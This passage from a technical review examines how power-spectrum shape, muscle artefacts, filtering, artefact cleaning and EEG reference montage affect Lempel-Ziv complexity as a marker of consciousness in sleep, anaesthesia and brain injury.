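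The remaining correlation of 0.52 is surprising, since dividing by surrogates is supposed to remove the influence of the spectrum. Patients with steep slopes may have more non-Gaussian activity, such as sharply shaped slow waves. The surrogates could also be responsible. A Fourier transform treats an epoch as a loop, so if the voltage climbs steadily for ten seconds, the sudden drop from the end back to the start adds high frequencies to the spectrum. This drop falls outside the recorded epoch, but in the surrogate the high frequencies spread through the whole epoch and raise its LZ. The ratio then falls below 1, particularly for signals with large slow waves. The 1 Hz filter reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

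Surrogates are also stationary, while recordings often are not. If the subject moves halfway through an epoch, the movement may make the recording's LZ differ from that of its surrogates. A ratio other than 1 therefore indicates only that the recording was not purely a stationary Gaussian process, which could be due to artefacts or brain activity.

The propofol data gave a different result. Schartner and colleagues report that normalising by phase-randomised data did not affect their findings, so the spectrum doesn't seem to account for the whole fall in LZ in those seven volunteers. This may be because they computed multichannel LZ, which also depends on relations between channels. In their simulation, independent random channels and identical copies of one channel scored very differently, although their power spectra were the same. Randomising the phases of each channel separately removes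 the relations between channels from the surrogates, so the ratio still reflects those relations. Adding the same random phases to all the channels would preserve them in the surrogates. The reduction argument can cover multichannel LZ only if "the spectrum" includes these relations.

A different kind of evidence supports the second premise. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2023), in *Spectrally and temporally resolved estimation of neural signal diversity*, introduced an alternative to LZ called Complexity via State-space Entropy Rate (CSER). It treats the recording as a noisy observation of a hidden state that changes according to a linear rule. After fitting such a model, the analyst uses it to predict each sample from the earlier ones. The variance of the errors, v, gives the entropy rate:

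h = ½ log₂(2πe v).

CSER needs no threshold and far less data than LZ. It is computed from a linear Gaussian model, which uses only the correlations between samples, so it depends only on the power spectrum. If the states differed in LZ mainly because of non-Gaussian activity, CSER could easily miss the difference.

The two measures agreed in all three datasets that Mediano and colleagues tested. Both were higher on LSD than on placebo (15 people), lower in dreamless non-REM sleep than in wakeful rest (nine people), and lower under ketamine and medetomidine than when awake (four monkeys). This is good evidence that a measure based only on the spectrum can reproduce the main findings, but it doesn't show that the two measures agree about individuals. One reviewer complained that the team had only compared the results side by side and should have correlated the values.

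### Whether the slope steepens

The third premise is well supported for ordinary sleep and propofol but not for brain injury. Medel and colleagues analysed recordings from two macaques, with 128 electrodes on the surface of the brain, and from two rats, with 16 electrodes. Under propofol, the slope of the power spectrum steepened and LZ fell in both species.

The team also tested whether the electrodes with the largest change in slope had the largest change in LZ. This relation was much weaker than in the simulations. Changes in slope accounted for 20 per cent of the variance in LZ changes when the team pooled all the animals, and 23 per cent when it fitted each animal separately. In one of the rats the relation was not significant. The paper describes the link between the two measures as one-to-one in both simulated and real data, but these figures don't support that for the real data.

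But the animal results are not strong evidence against the reduction argument either. The team fitted the slope only between 30 and 80 Hz but computed LZ from the whole signal. The large slow waves of anaesthesia strongly affect a median threshold but not a slope fitted above 30 Hz. A fairer test would predict each electrode's LZ from its full spectrum.

Höhn, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States*, compared two frequency ranges, 1–45 Hz and 30–45 Hz, by computing the slope and LZ in each from four-second epochs. They recorded 28 healthy young men on three nights each, and while the men rested, responded to tones, learned word pairs and recalled them. For LZ, they binarized the Hilbert amplitude at its median.

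| Comparison | Slope, 1–45 Hz | LZ, 1–45 Hz | Slope, 30–45 Hz | LZ, 30–45 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep non-REM sleep against waking | steeper | lower | steeper | slightly higher |
| REM against deep non-REM sleep | flatter | higher | steeper | little difference |
| Recalling words against rest | flatter | higher | flatter | lower |

In the broad range, LZ and the slope changed together, as the reduction argument predicts. In the narrow range, they moved in opposite directions during the tasks. Höhn and colleagues take this as clear evidence that the two measures are not redundant, although they call the measures redundant when computed from the full spectrum.

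The narrow-range result counts against equating LZ with the slope, but it is less clear whether it also counts against the argument about the full spectrum. With Gaussian noise in a narrow band, a flatter slope should make the amplitude fluctuate slightly faster and raise LZ. LZ instead fell during tasks, which suggests non-Gaussian activity, such as irregular bursts, or some effect of the filtering. Muscle activity is an obvious possible cause above 30 Hz, although the results changed little when the team controlled for the signal from chin electrodes. Phase-randomised surrogates of the filtered signals would help distinguish these explanations.

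REM sleep also shows that the premise depends on the frequency range. The broad-range slope was flatter in REM than in deep sleep, but the narrow-range slope was steeper in REM than in any other stage. If a steeper slope always meant less consciousness, the narrow-range result would imply that dreamers are less conscious than people in deep sleep.

Among the Paris patients, the relation between slope and consciousness depended more on the cause of the injury than on the frequency range. Maschke and colleagues found no relation between the slope and the level of consciousness across all patients. In those with traumatic brain injury or stroke, flatter slopes were associated with better behavioural scores (a correlation of 0.33). There was no such relation in patients whose brains had been short of oxygen, but those who later recovered responsiveness had steeper slopes than those who did not,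 a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.06). Maschke and colleagues suggest that an unusually flat slope in these patients reflects widespread cell death. A rise in LZ caused by such flattening would not be a sign of returning consciousness.

### Which frequencies account for the change

If LZ mostly reflects the spectrum, CSER can help show which frequency bands matter. The Kolmogorov-Szegő formula expresses CSER as an integral over frequencies, so integrating over one band gives that band's contribution, and the contributions of all the bands add up exactly to the total. LZ can't show this directly because a word count can't be split into frequency bands.

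Mediano and colleagues did this for the same three datasets. In each one, frequencies above 25 Hz, which they call gamma, contributed most to the difference between states. Under LSD, only gamma's contribution rose, while those of the other bands fell slightly. They conclude that high-frequency activity drives the changes in complexity.

A reviewer objected that gamma was by far the widest band, at 75 Hz compared with 3 Hz for delta (1–4 Hz). The formula gives every hertz equal weight, so if log power changed by the same amount everywhere, gamma would account for about three quarters of the total. The reviewer suggested dividing each contribution by the width of its band, in which case gamma might no longer stand out.

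Another problem is that Mediano and colleagues scale every signal to a variance of 1 before fitting the model. This is a sensible way to keep recordings with larger amplitudes from scoring higher, but it also means that a change in one band alters the scaled power in all the others. Suppose delta waves make up half of the variance in waking and triple in power under an anaesthetic, while power in the other bands stays the same. The total variance doubles, so scaling halves the power at every frequency outside delta.

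| Band | Width | Change in actual power | Change in scaled power | Contribution to entropy rate (bits per sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, 1–4 Hz | 3 Hz | × 3 | × 1.5 | +0.01 |
| Theta, 4–8 Hz | 4 Hz | none | × 0.5 | −0.02 |
| Alpha, 8–14 Hz | 6 Hz | none | × 0.5 | −0.03 |
| Beta, 14–25 Hz | 11 Hz | none | × 0.5 | −0.06 |
| Gamma, 25–100 Hz | 75 Hz | none | × 0.5 | −0.38 |

Gamma accounts for nearly four fifths of the fall in entropy, although only the delta waves have changed. The decomposition is mathematically correct, but it can't show which brain rhythm an anaesthetic affected. A plain power spectrum for each state, which another reviewer requested, would show this better.

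The LSD result is harder to explain this way. If the drug had only weakened one slow rhythm, scaling would have raised the contributions of all the other bands. Instead, gamma's contribution rose and all the others fell, so the balance of power shifted towards high frequencies, as it does when the slope flattens. Muscle tension could produce the same shift, since muscle signals are strong above 25 Hz.

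### Predictable, explained or replaceable

Critics and defenders of LZ often argue about different claims: that the power spectrum predicts LZ, that it explains why LZ differs between states, or that it could replace LZ in practice. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

There is a strong case that the power spectrum predicts single-channel LZ in broadband recordings, based on the mathematics of Gaussian signals, the correlation of 0.93 in patients and the agreement between LZ and CSER. The slope alone predicts LZ less reliably because it leaves out rhythms. In the broad frequency range, Höhn and colleagues found that LZ was higher with the eyes open than closed, while the slope did not differ. They attribute this to the alpha rhythm, which is stronger with the eyes closed. Their method removes the alpha peak before fitting the slope, but the peak still affects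 LZ.

Maschke and colleagues found that the relation between LZ and diagnosis disappeared once they controlled for the slope. 84 patients are too few to establish which of two such similar measures matters, even though the result seems to favour the slope. Controlling for LZ instead would probably remove the slope's effect too, because the slope correlated less strongly with the behavioural score than LZ did.

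The spectral slope and LZ may also share a cause, with neither explaining the other. Medel and colleagues simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and varied the strength of inhibition from a quarter to four times its normal value. Stronger inhibition both steepened the slope and lowered LZ. If anaesthetics act in this way, they shift the brain towards inhibition, and that shift changes both measures.

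If complexity means entropy rate, a Gaussian signal with a steeper spectrum is less complex because it is more predictable, so its lower LZ is correct. Maschke and colleagues hypothesised that the loss of LZ is a by-product of the slope "rather than an actual change of complexity", but this contrast is misleading under that definition. The reduction argument does, however, undermine the inference from a fall in LZ to a further loss of variety beyond what the spectrum already shows.

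Whether the spectral slope can replace LZ is a practical question. Even if LZ contains no information beyond the power spectrum, it can still be a good marker, because it might summarise the relevant parts of the spectrum better than the slope does. In direct comparisons, neither measure consistently performs better.

| States compared | Alternative to LZ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waking and propofol anaesthesia (Schartner and colleagues) | share of power at 1–4 Hz | about equal |
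| Diagnosis after traumatic injury or stroke (Maschke and colleagues) | slope, 1–45 Hz | LZ somewhat better |
| Sleep stages (Höhn and colleagues) | slope, 1–45 Hz | slope better |
| Rest and mental tasks (Höhn and colleagues) | slope, 1–45 Hz | LZ better |
| Sleep stages, and rest and tasks (Höhn and colleagues) | slope, with both measures at 30–45 Hz | slope better |

Höhn and colleagues recommend the slope for most purposes. It took less than a third as long to compute, and its narrow-range version was the only measure that consistently tracked how well the men responded to the tones. *Brain signal complexity and aperiodicity predict human corticospinal excitability* gives more support for using both the slope and EEG complexity. Each helped to predict how readily the motor pathway responds to a magnetic pulse, beyond what power in separate frequency bands could predict.

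Replacing LZ with the slope would still require arbitrary settings. Medel and colleagues fitted the slope at 30–80 Hz and Maschke and colleagues at 1–45 Hz. Höhn and colleagues used different fitting methods for their two ranges, because rhythmic peaks would have distorted a straight-line fit over the broad range. CSER avoids both the threshold and the slope fit, but it still depends on the sampling rate and the filter.

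Montoya and colleagues propose that studies of LZ routinely report how it relates to autocorrelation and other simple statistics before giving it any special meaning. This would take very little work. But to show that LZ adds something useful, researchers would have to predict the state of new patients from their full spectrum, then test whether including LZ makes the predictions more accurate. Maschke and colleagues controlled only for the slope, and Höhn and colleagues tested the two measures separately, so neither study shows whether LZ improves on the full spectrum.

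## Muscle activity and the choice of frequency range

Mediano and colleagues found that frequencies above 25 Hz contributed most to differences in entropy between states. Scalp electrodes also pick up muscle activity at those frequencies. Muthukumaraswamy (2013), in *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG*, puts muscle signals at about 20 to 300 Hz, which completely overlaps the brain's gamma activity. Signals from the jaw muscles are strongest at 50–60 Hz, and those from the forehead muscle at 30–40 Hz. Muscle signals can reach 100 microvolts at electrodes near the temples, whereas fast brain rhythms may be smaller than 1 microvolt.

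*Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG*, a study of single motor units (each a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls), found that some head muscles stay active even at rest, so sitting still does not stop them from contaminating the EEG.

The best measurements of muscle activity in scalp recordings come from experiments at Flinders University in Australia, where healthy volunteers stayed awake while a drug paralysed their muscles. Even near the centre of the scalp, power was about 5 times higher without paralysis at 40 Hz, and about 10 times higher at 80 Hz. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that muscle power is 5 to 200 times brain power between 50 and 100 Hz over much of the scalp. In the beta band, total power without paralysis was about twice the level during paralysis, and the ratio was higher towards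 the edges of the scalp. The volunteers rested their heads on a recliner, so people who hold their heads up probably produce more neck muscle activity.

### How muscle noise raises LZ

A muscle signal is the sum of many short pulses from fibres that fire at irregular times. Its power is spread over a wide range of frequencies, so it resembles white noise. Adding it to a slow wave creates extra threshold crossings. For example, the voltages 4, 2, 1, −1, −2, −4 cross zero once and become 111000. If muscle noise lowers the third sample by 2 and raises the fourth by 2, the voltages cross zero three times and become 110100.

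A little muscle noise can have a large effect. Suppose neighbouring samples of the brain's signal have a correlation of 0.95, and muscle noise, independent from sample to sample, increases the variance by a tenth. The correlation falls to 0.95/1.1, or 0.86. By the arcsine law, a Gaussian signal then switches symbol in 17 per cent of steps instead of 10, and the upper limit on the string's entropy rate rises from 0.47 to 0.65 bits per sample.

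Sleep and anaesthesia relax the muscles, which removes this noise and lowers LZ even if brain activity stays the same. Comparing wakefulness with unconsciousness can't separate the two causes, because muscle tone and consciousness change together.

### Awake but paralysed

*An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) separated them by re-analysing Flinders recordings from 2006 to 2008. Ten people volunteered, but four could not tolerate the airway mask while awake. The other six, aged 40 to 73, rested with their eyes closed and then received the paralysing drug cisatracurium. A tight cuff kept the drug out of one forearm, so they could still signal with that hand for up to 18 minutes. After the experimenters released the cuff, the volunteers received propofol while still paralysed.

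The team took two minutes of EEG from each state and computed single-channel LZ in five-second epochs. The recordings had 115 channels, downsampled to 250 samples a second. The listed preprocessing includes a 1 Hz high-pass filter but no step to remove muscle activity, and the only upper limit on frequency came from the recording and the downsampling.

Mean LZ was 0.84 in the normal waking state, 0.62 when the volunteers were awake but paralysed, and 0.55 when they were sedated and paralysed. Paralysis alone therefore accounted for 0.22 of the total fall of 0.29. The fall was greatest at the outer electrodes, near the large muscles, as expected if muscle noise had raised the waking values.

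For each measure, Halder and colleagues then trained a classifier to make the usual distinction between normal waking and sedation. They trained it on five volunteers at a time and tested it on the sixth.

| Measure | Normal waking epochs labelled aware | Awake, paralysed epochs labelled aware | Sedated, paralysed epochs labelled aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZ | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Gamma power | 100% | 1% | 4% |
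| Spectral slope, 20–40 Hz | 100% | 15% | 2% |
| Beta power | 99% | 33% | 4% |
| Spectral slope, 1–20 Hz | 89% | 80% | 4% |
| Theta power | 94% | 88% | 24% |
| Alpha power | 98% | 93% | 7% |

LZ performed almost perfectly on the usual contrast but misclassified every epoch from people who were awake but paralysed. Permutation entropy did little better, labelling only 3 per cent of those epochs as aware. The slope performed well below 20 Hz but poorly above it. The poor performance above 20 Hz is a concern for the 30–45 Hz slope that performed well in Höhn and colleagues' sleep study, although they controlled for the signal from chin electrodes.

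LZ may have differed between the two paralysed states even though the score was 0 per cent. A cut-off halfway between the normal waking and sedated averages would be about 0.70, and the awake-paralysed average of 0.62 is below it, on the sedated side. A lower cut-off might do better, but the confusion persisted even when the team included awake-paralysed epochs in the training data.

In a wider search of 55 measures, LZ restricted to the beta band correctly labelled 64 per cent of the awake-paralysed epochs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 to 81 per cent. LZ restricted to the theta band was nearly useless for all three states. The best measures used power between 1 and 20 Hz, but the team chose them after trying many candidates on the same six people.

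Six people are too few for precise error rates. The confidence interval for LZ's 0 per cent error rate reaches 39 per cent, and the interval for alpha power runs from 44 to 97 per cent. The difference in LZ between the two paralysed states was not statistically significant. (The paper calls it an increase, but the averages it reports show a fall.) However, LZ changed in the same direction in all six volunteers, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that LZ can't detect sedation without muscle activity.

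The team also could not verify that the sedated volunteers were unconscious. The volunteers could no longer signal with the forearm, and the propofol doses were for deep sedation rather than surgical anaesthesia. None remembered anything from that period, but propofol also impairs memory. This uncertainty weakens conclusions about sedation but doesn't affect the main result, because the volunteers were certainly awake in the state that LZ misclassified.

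Paralysis might also change brain activity itself. Pope and colleagues suggest that their volunteers became more relaxed once paralysed, which would explain slightly stronger alpha waves at the back of the head. But relaxation is unlikely to explain a large fall in LZ that was greatest near the muscles.

The problem matters in surgery because anaesthetists use paralysing drugs in 62 per cent of general anaesthetics, and about 1 patient in 900 later remembers having been awake. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (2025), a study of a commercial anaesthesia monitor in awake volunteers, warns that tests without paralysis can be misleading for paralysed patients. Alpha power is not a general replacement for LZ either, because propofol strengthens alpha waves at the front of the head but other anaesthetics affect them differently.

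### Moving the filter limits

The simplest way to reduce muscle noise is to apply a low-pass filter at 20 or 30 Hz. This also removes the brain's gamma activity, because the filter removes high frequencies regardless of their source. Some muscle activity remains, because it can extend down to 5 Hz or lower, as Ferenets (2007) notes in *EEG Patterns and Regularity Properties during Propofol Induced Anesthesia/Sedation*.

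Cutting high frequencies can also change how LZ responds to a drug. Ferenets's thesis includes a study of 45 patients who received propofol in four-minute steps, along with the opioid remifentanil at one of three doses, one of which was zero. At each step, the experimenters rated how alert the patients were. The analysis divided the EEG into 15-second segments and compared filters with lower limits of 0.5, 2 and 6 Hz and upper limits of 19, 32 and 47 Hz.

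In the 15 patients who received only propofol, approximate entropy fell fairly steadily as sedation deepened when the filter kept 2–47 Hz. LZ stayed level or rose slightly for the first 12 minutes before falling, and the early rise was larger with a 2–32 Hz filter. Ferenets reports that other measures also generally stop falling steadily when the filter removes high frequencies or keeps more of the low ones. When LZ rises before it falls, the same value can occur at two depths of sedation, which makes it a poor guide for an anaesthetist. Remifentanil made all the measures track alertness less well.

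The early rise has at least two explanations. Light propofol sedation often increases beta activity, which a 2–32 Hz filter keeps. A wider filter also includes muscle activity, which may decline from the start and hide the rise. Approximate entropy jumped after each alertness check, and the jumps were smaller when the filter removed high frequencies. Ferenets attributes the jumps to the patients being briefly roused, but the patients may also have tensed their muscles.

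The rat study *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* shows that the choice of frequency range can determine which drug appears to lower LZ. Eight rats received ketamine and eight received propofol, and skull screws recorded EEG over the frontal and parietal cortex. The team computed LZ from the Hilbert amplitude in three ranges and repeated the analysis with phase-randomised surrogates. The table compares anaesthesia with waking.

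| Frequency range | LZ, ketamine | LZ, propofol | Phase-normalised LZ, ketamine | Phase-normalised LZ, propofol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–175 Hz | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| 0.5–55 Hz | no significant change | lower in parietal cortex only | lower | lower |
| 65–175 Hz | lower | no significant change | lower | no significant change |

Earlier human studies of ketamine anaesthesia had filtered out everything above 55 Hz, and some reported that complexity was preserved. The rat team argues that the filter may have hidden a fall in complexity. But in the team's own data, phase-normalised LZ fell under ketamine even in the 0.5–55 Hz range, which suggests that the normalisation matters as much as the filter.

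As the ketamine wore off, ordinary LZ rose above its waking level in the two ranges that included low frequencies, even though the rats could not yet turn themselves upright. Phase normalisation removed this rise, so it probably came from a change in the spectrum.

The rats were not paralysed, so muscle activity could have contributed to the high-frequency results. However, both drugs immobilised the animals and only ketamine lowered LZ at 65–175 Hz, so muscle relaxation alone doesn't explain the difference between the drugs. The comparison can't rule out muscle noise completely, because LZ within a narrow frequency range depends on the signal's pattern and hardly at all on its power.

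### Separating muscle from brain signals

Independent component analysis (ICA) can remove some muscle activity without discarding a whole frequency range. It models each channel as a weighted sum of hidden sources and estimates sources that are as independent as possible. The analyst deletes the sources that look like muscle activity and reconstructs the channels from the rest. Muscle sources typically have a flat spectrum and are strongest near the edge of the scalp.

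ICA can't produce more sources than channels, but the head has many muscles whose fibres fire separately. *Removal of muscular artifacts in EEG signals* notes that some sources therefore contain both brain and muscle activity. Deleting a mixed source loses brain activity, and keeping it leaves muscle noise in the recording. Analysts may also disagree about which sources to delete.

Pope and colleagues tested such methods on six volunteers by comparing cleaned recordings made without paralysis with recordings made while the same people were paralysed. They also tried canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds sources whose successive samples are strongly correlated, and used a trained classifier to recognise the muscle sources. Either method could be followed by a surface Laplacian, which emphasises activity directly under each electrode.

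| Cleaning method | Muscle power left at 13–30 Hz | Muscle power left at 30–100 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | little at most electrodes | a lot |
| CCA with classifier | little | a lot |
| Laplacian alone | little near the centre | little near the centre, a lot at the edges |
| CCA with classifier, then Laplacian | almost none | almost none |

ICA and CCA raised the highest usable frequency over the central scalp from about 20 Hz to about 40 Hz. Pope and colleagues recommend recording from at least 64 channels, then applying ICA or CCA, and then a Laplacian. Muthukumaraswamy mentions an earlier study in which the Laplacian did not remove the contamination when volunteers deliberately tensed their muscles, so it may work less well for strong contractions.

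These tests measured power, not LZ. Cleaning poses a further problem for LZ because analysts recognise muscle sources partly by their flat spectra, and sources with flat spectra also have high LZ. Cleaning therefore tends to remove the most irregular parts of a recording, whether they come from muscle or brain. If waking recordings contain more of these sources, cleaning will shrink the difference between waking and anaesthesia, even if some of that difference was real. Computing LZ on the Flinders recordings after applying the best cleaning method would show whether the awake-paralysed and normal waking values then agree, and would require no new volunteers.

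Near the centre of the head, MEG is less affected by muscle activity because magnetic fields weaken quickly with distance from the muscle. The rise in LZ under LSD also appeared in MEG data that Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues had filtered to 1–30 Hz. Muscle tension is therefore unlikely to explain all of the rise, although some muscle activity remains below 30 Hz.

### REM sleep and recordings inside the skull

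*Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, a 2026 review, reports that EEG complexity is generally higher in REM than in non-REM sleep, even though most muscles are more relaxed in REM. This suggests that muscle tone doesn't explain all the changes in LZ. The eye muscles are active in REM, however, and could add some noise, mostly at the front of the head.

Recordings from inside the brain make this explanation less likely. For *Lempel-Ziv complexity of cortical activity during sleep and waking in rats*, Abásolo, Simons and colleagues (2015) implanted fine wires about 1.5 millimetres deep in the frontal cortex of 11 rats. LZ in four-second epochs was substantially lower in non-REM sleep than in waking or REM sleep. During REM sleep, the muscle recordings showed only heartbeats and occasional twitches. The reference electrode was a screw above the cerebellum, so the signal could have included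 some neck muscle activity. But this activity can't easily explain why LZ was high in REM sleep, when there is almost no muscle tone.

Abásolo and colleagues also cite an earlier rat study that computed LZ from spike trains, which record when neurons fire. LZ rose by about 30 per cent when the animals woke up. Spike trains contain very little muscle noise, but a higher firing rate could raise LZ without making spike timing any less regular.

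The closest equivalent for anaesthesia is Medel and colleagues' finding that LZ fell under propofol in recordings from the surface of the macaque brain. Together with the sleep results, this is strong evidence that part of the change in LZ comes from the brain. It doesn't show how much of the change measured at the scalp comes from the brain, and in Halder and colleagues' unfiltered recordings most of that change seems to have come from muscle.

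Recordings from inside the human skull also show that the change varies between brain regions. Olejarczyk, Gotman and Frauscher (2022), in *Region-specific complexity of the intracranial EEG in the sleeping human brain*, analysed 1,772 electrode locations in 38 cortical regions, using the Higuchi fractal dimension, which measures how jagged a signal is, instead of LZ. The fractal dimension generally increased with wakefulness and was highest in the frontal lobe during waking. It did not differ between waking and the N2 stage of non-REM sleep in temporo-occipital regions, or between any two states in the transverse temporal gyrus, which processes sound.

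## Channels, reference montage and spatial scale

Each scalp electrode records a weighted sum of sources from more than one brain region, because current from each source spreads through the skull and scalp to many electrodes (volume conduction). Each EEG channel is the difference between this sum and the reference that the montage specifies. Changing the montage only replaces each channel with a linear combination of the old ones, but this can move LZ from one end of its range to the other.

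### Two sources and two electrodes

Suppose source x is a square wave that repeats 2, 2, −2, −2, and source y jumps at random between 1 and −1. One electrode records x + y and another records x − y, both relative to a distant reference electrode that picks up neither source. The threshold is 0.

| Signal | Samples | String |
|---|---|---|
| Source x | 2, 2, −2, −2, 2, 2, −2, −2 | 11001100 |
| Source y | 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 10010111 |
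| Electrode 1, x + y | 3, 1, −3, −1, 1, 3, −1, −1 | 11001100 |
| Electrode 2, x − y | 1, 3, −1, −3, 3, 1, −3, −3 | 11001100 |
| Electrode 1 minus electrode 2, 2y | 2, −2, −2, 2, −2, 2, 2, 2 | 10010111 |

Because x is always larger than y, the sign of x determines every symbol at both electrodes. Over 2,500 samples, the resulting periodic string has four words and a normalised LZ of 0.02. The difference between the electrodes is 2y, which gives a random string with an LZ of about 1.

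Switching to an average reference can produce this result without losing any data. If the reference electrode, which reads 0, counts as a third channel, the mean is 2x/3 and the new channels are x/3 + y, x/3 − y and −2x/3. Subtracting the third channel from the other two restores the original recording exactly. But x/3 is only ±0.67, so the sign of y now determines the symbols in the first two channels, and their LZ rises from the minimum to the maximum.

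The reason is that thresholding is not linear, and it discards a different part of the data in each version. Measures without a threshold, such as sample entropy, also change if the analyst computes them channel by channel, because each new channel is a different mixture. (The same is true of activations in an artificial neural network.)

### What each reference removes

The average reference relies on the assumption that voltages over the whole head sum to about zero. According to *Does Re-referencing Matter?* (2025), this assumption holds only for a spherical head with evenly distributed sources. The average reference distorts local activity when electrodes cover only part of the head, when activity is asymmetric (as in some diseases), or when the source is deep in the brain.

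A linked-mastoid reference subtracts the average of two electrodes on the bones behind the ears. These electrodes are close to the jaw and neck muscles, so the subtraction adds muscle activity to every channel. That would probably raise single-channel LZ over the whole scalp, but would also make the channels more alike, which lowers multichannel LZ.

A bipolar montage uses the difference between two neighbouring electrodes. Both this montage and the surface Laplacian cancel any voltage that all electrodes share, as *Impact of the reference choice on scalp EEG connectivity estimation* (2018) explains, so the original reference no longer matters. They also cancel brain activity shared by neighbouring electrodes. A Laplacian with closely spaced neighbours amplifies noise and weakens activity that spreads over more than about a centimetre.

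Removing shared activity usually raises LZ, because slow waves tend to be widespread. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes pick up the same slow wave, with a variance of 9 and a correlation of 0.95 between successive samples. Each also picks up its own local activity, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The correlation in each channel is the average of the two, weighted by variance:

(9 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.885.

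Subtracting one electrode's signal from the other cancels the slow wave, and the correlation in the difference is 0.3. If the signals are Gaussian, the string's entropy rate is at most 0.62 bits per sample for each electrode and 0.97 for the difference. This fits the inverse relation between LZ and autocorrelation that Montoya and colleagues found across resting EEG channels.

A bipolar or Laplacian montage should therefore reduce whatever part of the fall in LZ under anaesthesia comes from widespread slow waves. It doesn't seem to remove the fall entirely, since Schartner and colleagues found lower LZ under propofol with a Laplacian. Mashour and colleagues found lower LZ under isoflurane with an average reference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show which montage gives the larger fall.

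### Four references on the same recordings

Trujillo, Stanfield and Vela (2017) compared references directly in *The Effect of Electroencephalogram (EEG) Reference Choice on Information-Theoretic Measures*, although they did not compute LZ. They recorded 72 channels from 22 students resting with their eyes open and closed, then applied linked mastoids, an average reference, a Laplacian and an "infinity" reference, which uses a head model to estimate the voltage relative to a point infinitely far away.

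Their two measures describe how channels depend on one another:

integration = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)

interaction complexity = H(X) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all other channels)

H(X) is the joint entropy of all channels and H(Xᵢ) is the entropy of channel i. Integration and interaction complexity are both 0 if the channels are independent. As dependence grows, integration keeps rising, while interaction complexity rises and then falls. The table gives the averages for 4–13 Hz, in bits.

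| Reference | Complexity, eyes closed | Complexity, eyes open | Integration, eyes closed | Integration, eyes open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked mastoids | 67.2 | 70.9 | 197.8 | 184.8 |
| Average | 69.8 | 74.2 | 179.2 | 167.7 |
| Infinity | 69.6 | 74.1 | 181.0 | 168.9 |
| Laplacian | 78.6 | 80.8 | 156.5 | 152.7 |

With every reference, opening the eyes lowered integration and raised complexity. The rise in complexity was only 2 to 4 bits, whereas switching from mastoids to the Laplacian raised it by 10 to 11. Average complexity with eyes closed under the Laplacian was higher than with eyes open under any other reference, so a cut-off from one montage would be useless in another.

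Trujillo and colleagues recommend the Laplacian, partly because it reduces volume conduction. It also gave the smallest difference between the two states, only 0.7 bits at 14–30 Hz, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 for the other references. Volume conduction may have inflated the larger differences, or the Laplacian may have removed widespread activity that really changes when people open their eyes. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

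The direction of the effect also depended on whether the voltages were adjusted to follow a bell curve. Trujillo and colleagues made this adjustment in each one-second trial because their formulas assume Gaussian signals. *On the Operational Utility of Measures of Multichannel EEGs* (2021) reports that, without it, their data gave a higher value with the eyes closed, as several earlier studies had found. The analyses for all four references used the adjustment, so their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than it first appears.

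Mixing references within a dataset can also cause problems. López, Gross and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Two Common Reference Points for EEGs*, trained a classifier on clinical recordings from a large archive in which linked-ear and average references each account for about 45 per cent of the data. The classifier scored 77.2 per cent when trained on linked-ear recordings, 61.4 per cent on average-referenced ones and 71.4 per cent on both. The two sets of recordings may have differed in other ways, so the reference may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who computes LZ on such an archive should convert all recordings to the same montage first.

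*Genuine and Spurious Phase Synchronization Strengths during Consciousness and General Anesthesia* repeated its analysis of synchrony between channels with a single ear electrode as the reference, an average reference and two bipolar montages, one front to back and the other side to side. This design would suit LZ well.

### How many electrodes, and where

Electrodes added to an already dense cap largely duplicate their neighbours' signals. Schartner and colleagues' simulation showed that duplicated channels lower multichannel LZ, so a dense cap should give a lower score than a sparse one on the same head. They also found broadly the same result with 5 to 100 electrodes, but that result was the difference between waking and anaesthesia, not the score itself.

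Hospital recordings often have few usable electrodes. *Entropy Metrics Correlating with Higher Residual Functioning*, a study of patients with disorders of consciousness, recorded from 19 electrodes and kept ten, leaving out the sites most exposed to muscle activity. It grouped the ten into five regions and also by hemisphere. With two channels per region, multichannel LZ is much closer to single-channel LZ than it is with 25 channels. The Laplacian is also a rough estimate with 19 electrodes because neighbouring electrodes are several centimetres apart.

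Some drug effects seem to appear only at certain sites. In *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, psilocybin raised single-channel LZ at the back of the head and near the midline at the front. The increase covered fewer channels with eyes open. Dividing LZ by its value in phase-shuffled surrogates left an effect in only a few scattered channels, so much of the regional pattern came from the power spectrum.

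Showing that a change in LZ differs between brain regions requires a direct test of the difference. In the rat study *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity*, broadband LZ rose above its original waking level as the animals recovered from propofol. The rise was significant over the frontal cortex (p < 0.05) but not over the parietal cortex (p = 0.09), and these results are compatible with the same rise in both regions.

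Approximate entropy can be quite uniform across the scalp. In one group of volunteers, average baseline values at five frontal and parietal positions ranged from 0.68 to 0.70, while the standard deviation between people was about 0.05.

Electrodes inside the skull show more detail. Kalamangalam, Chelaru and Babajani-Feremi (2025), in *Gradients in signal complexity of sleep-wake intracerebral EEG*, mapped sample entropy over the whole cortical surface in waking and three stages of sleep. In earlier work on the side of the frontal lobe, they found that a contact's sample entropy predicted how strongly that contact was connected to others. They argue that differences in entropy between contacts must ultimately come from the cell structure and wiring of the cortex under each one. If so, averaging LZ over channels combines regions with different normal values, and losing a few bad channels can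 shift the average.

### Single-channel and multichannel LZ on the same data

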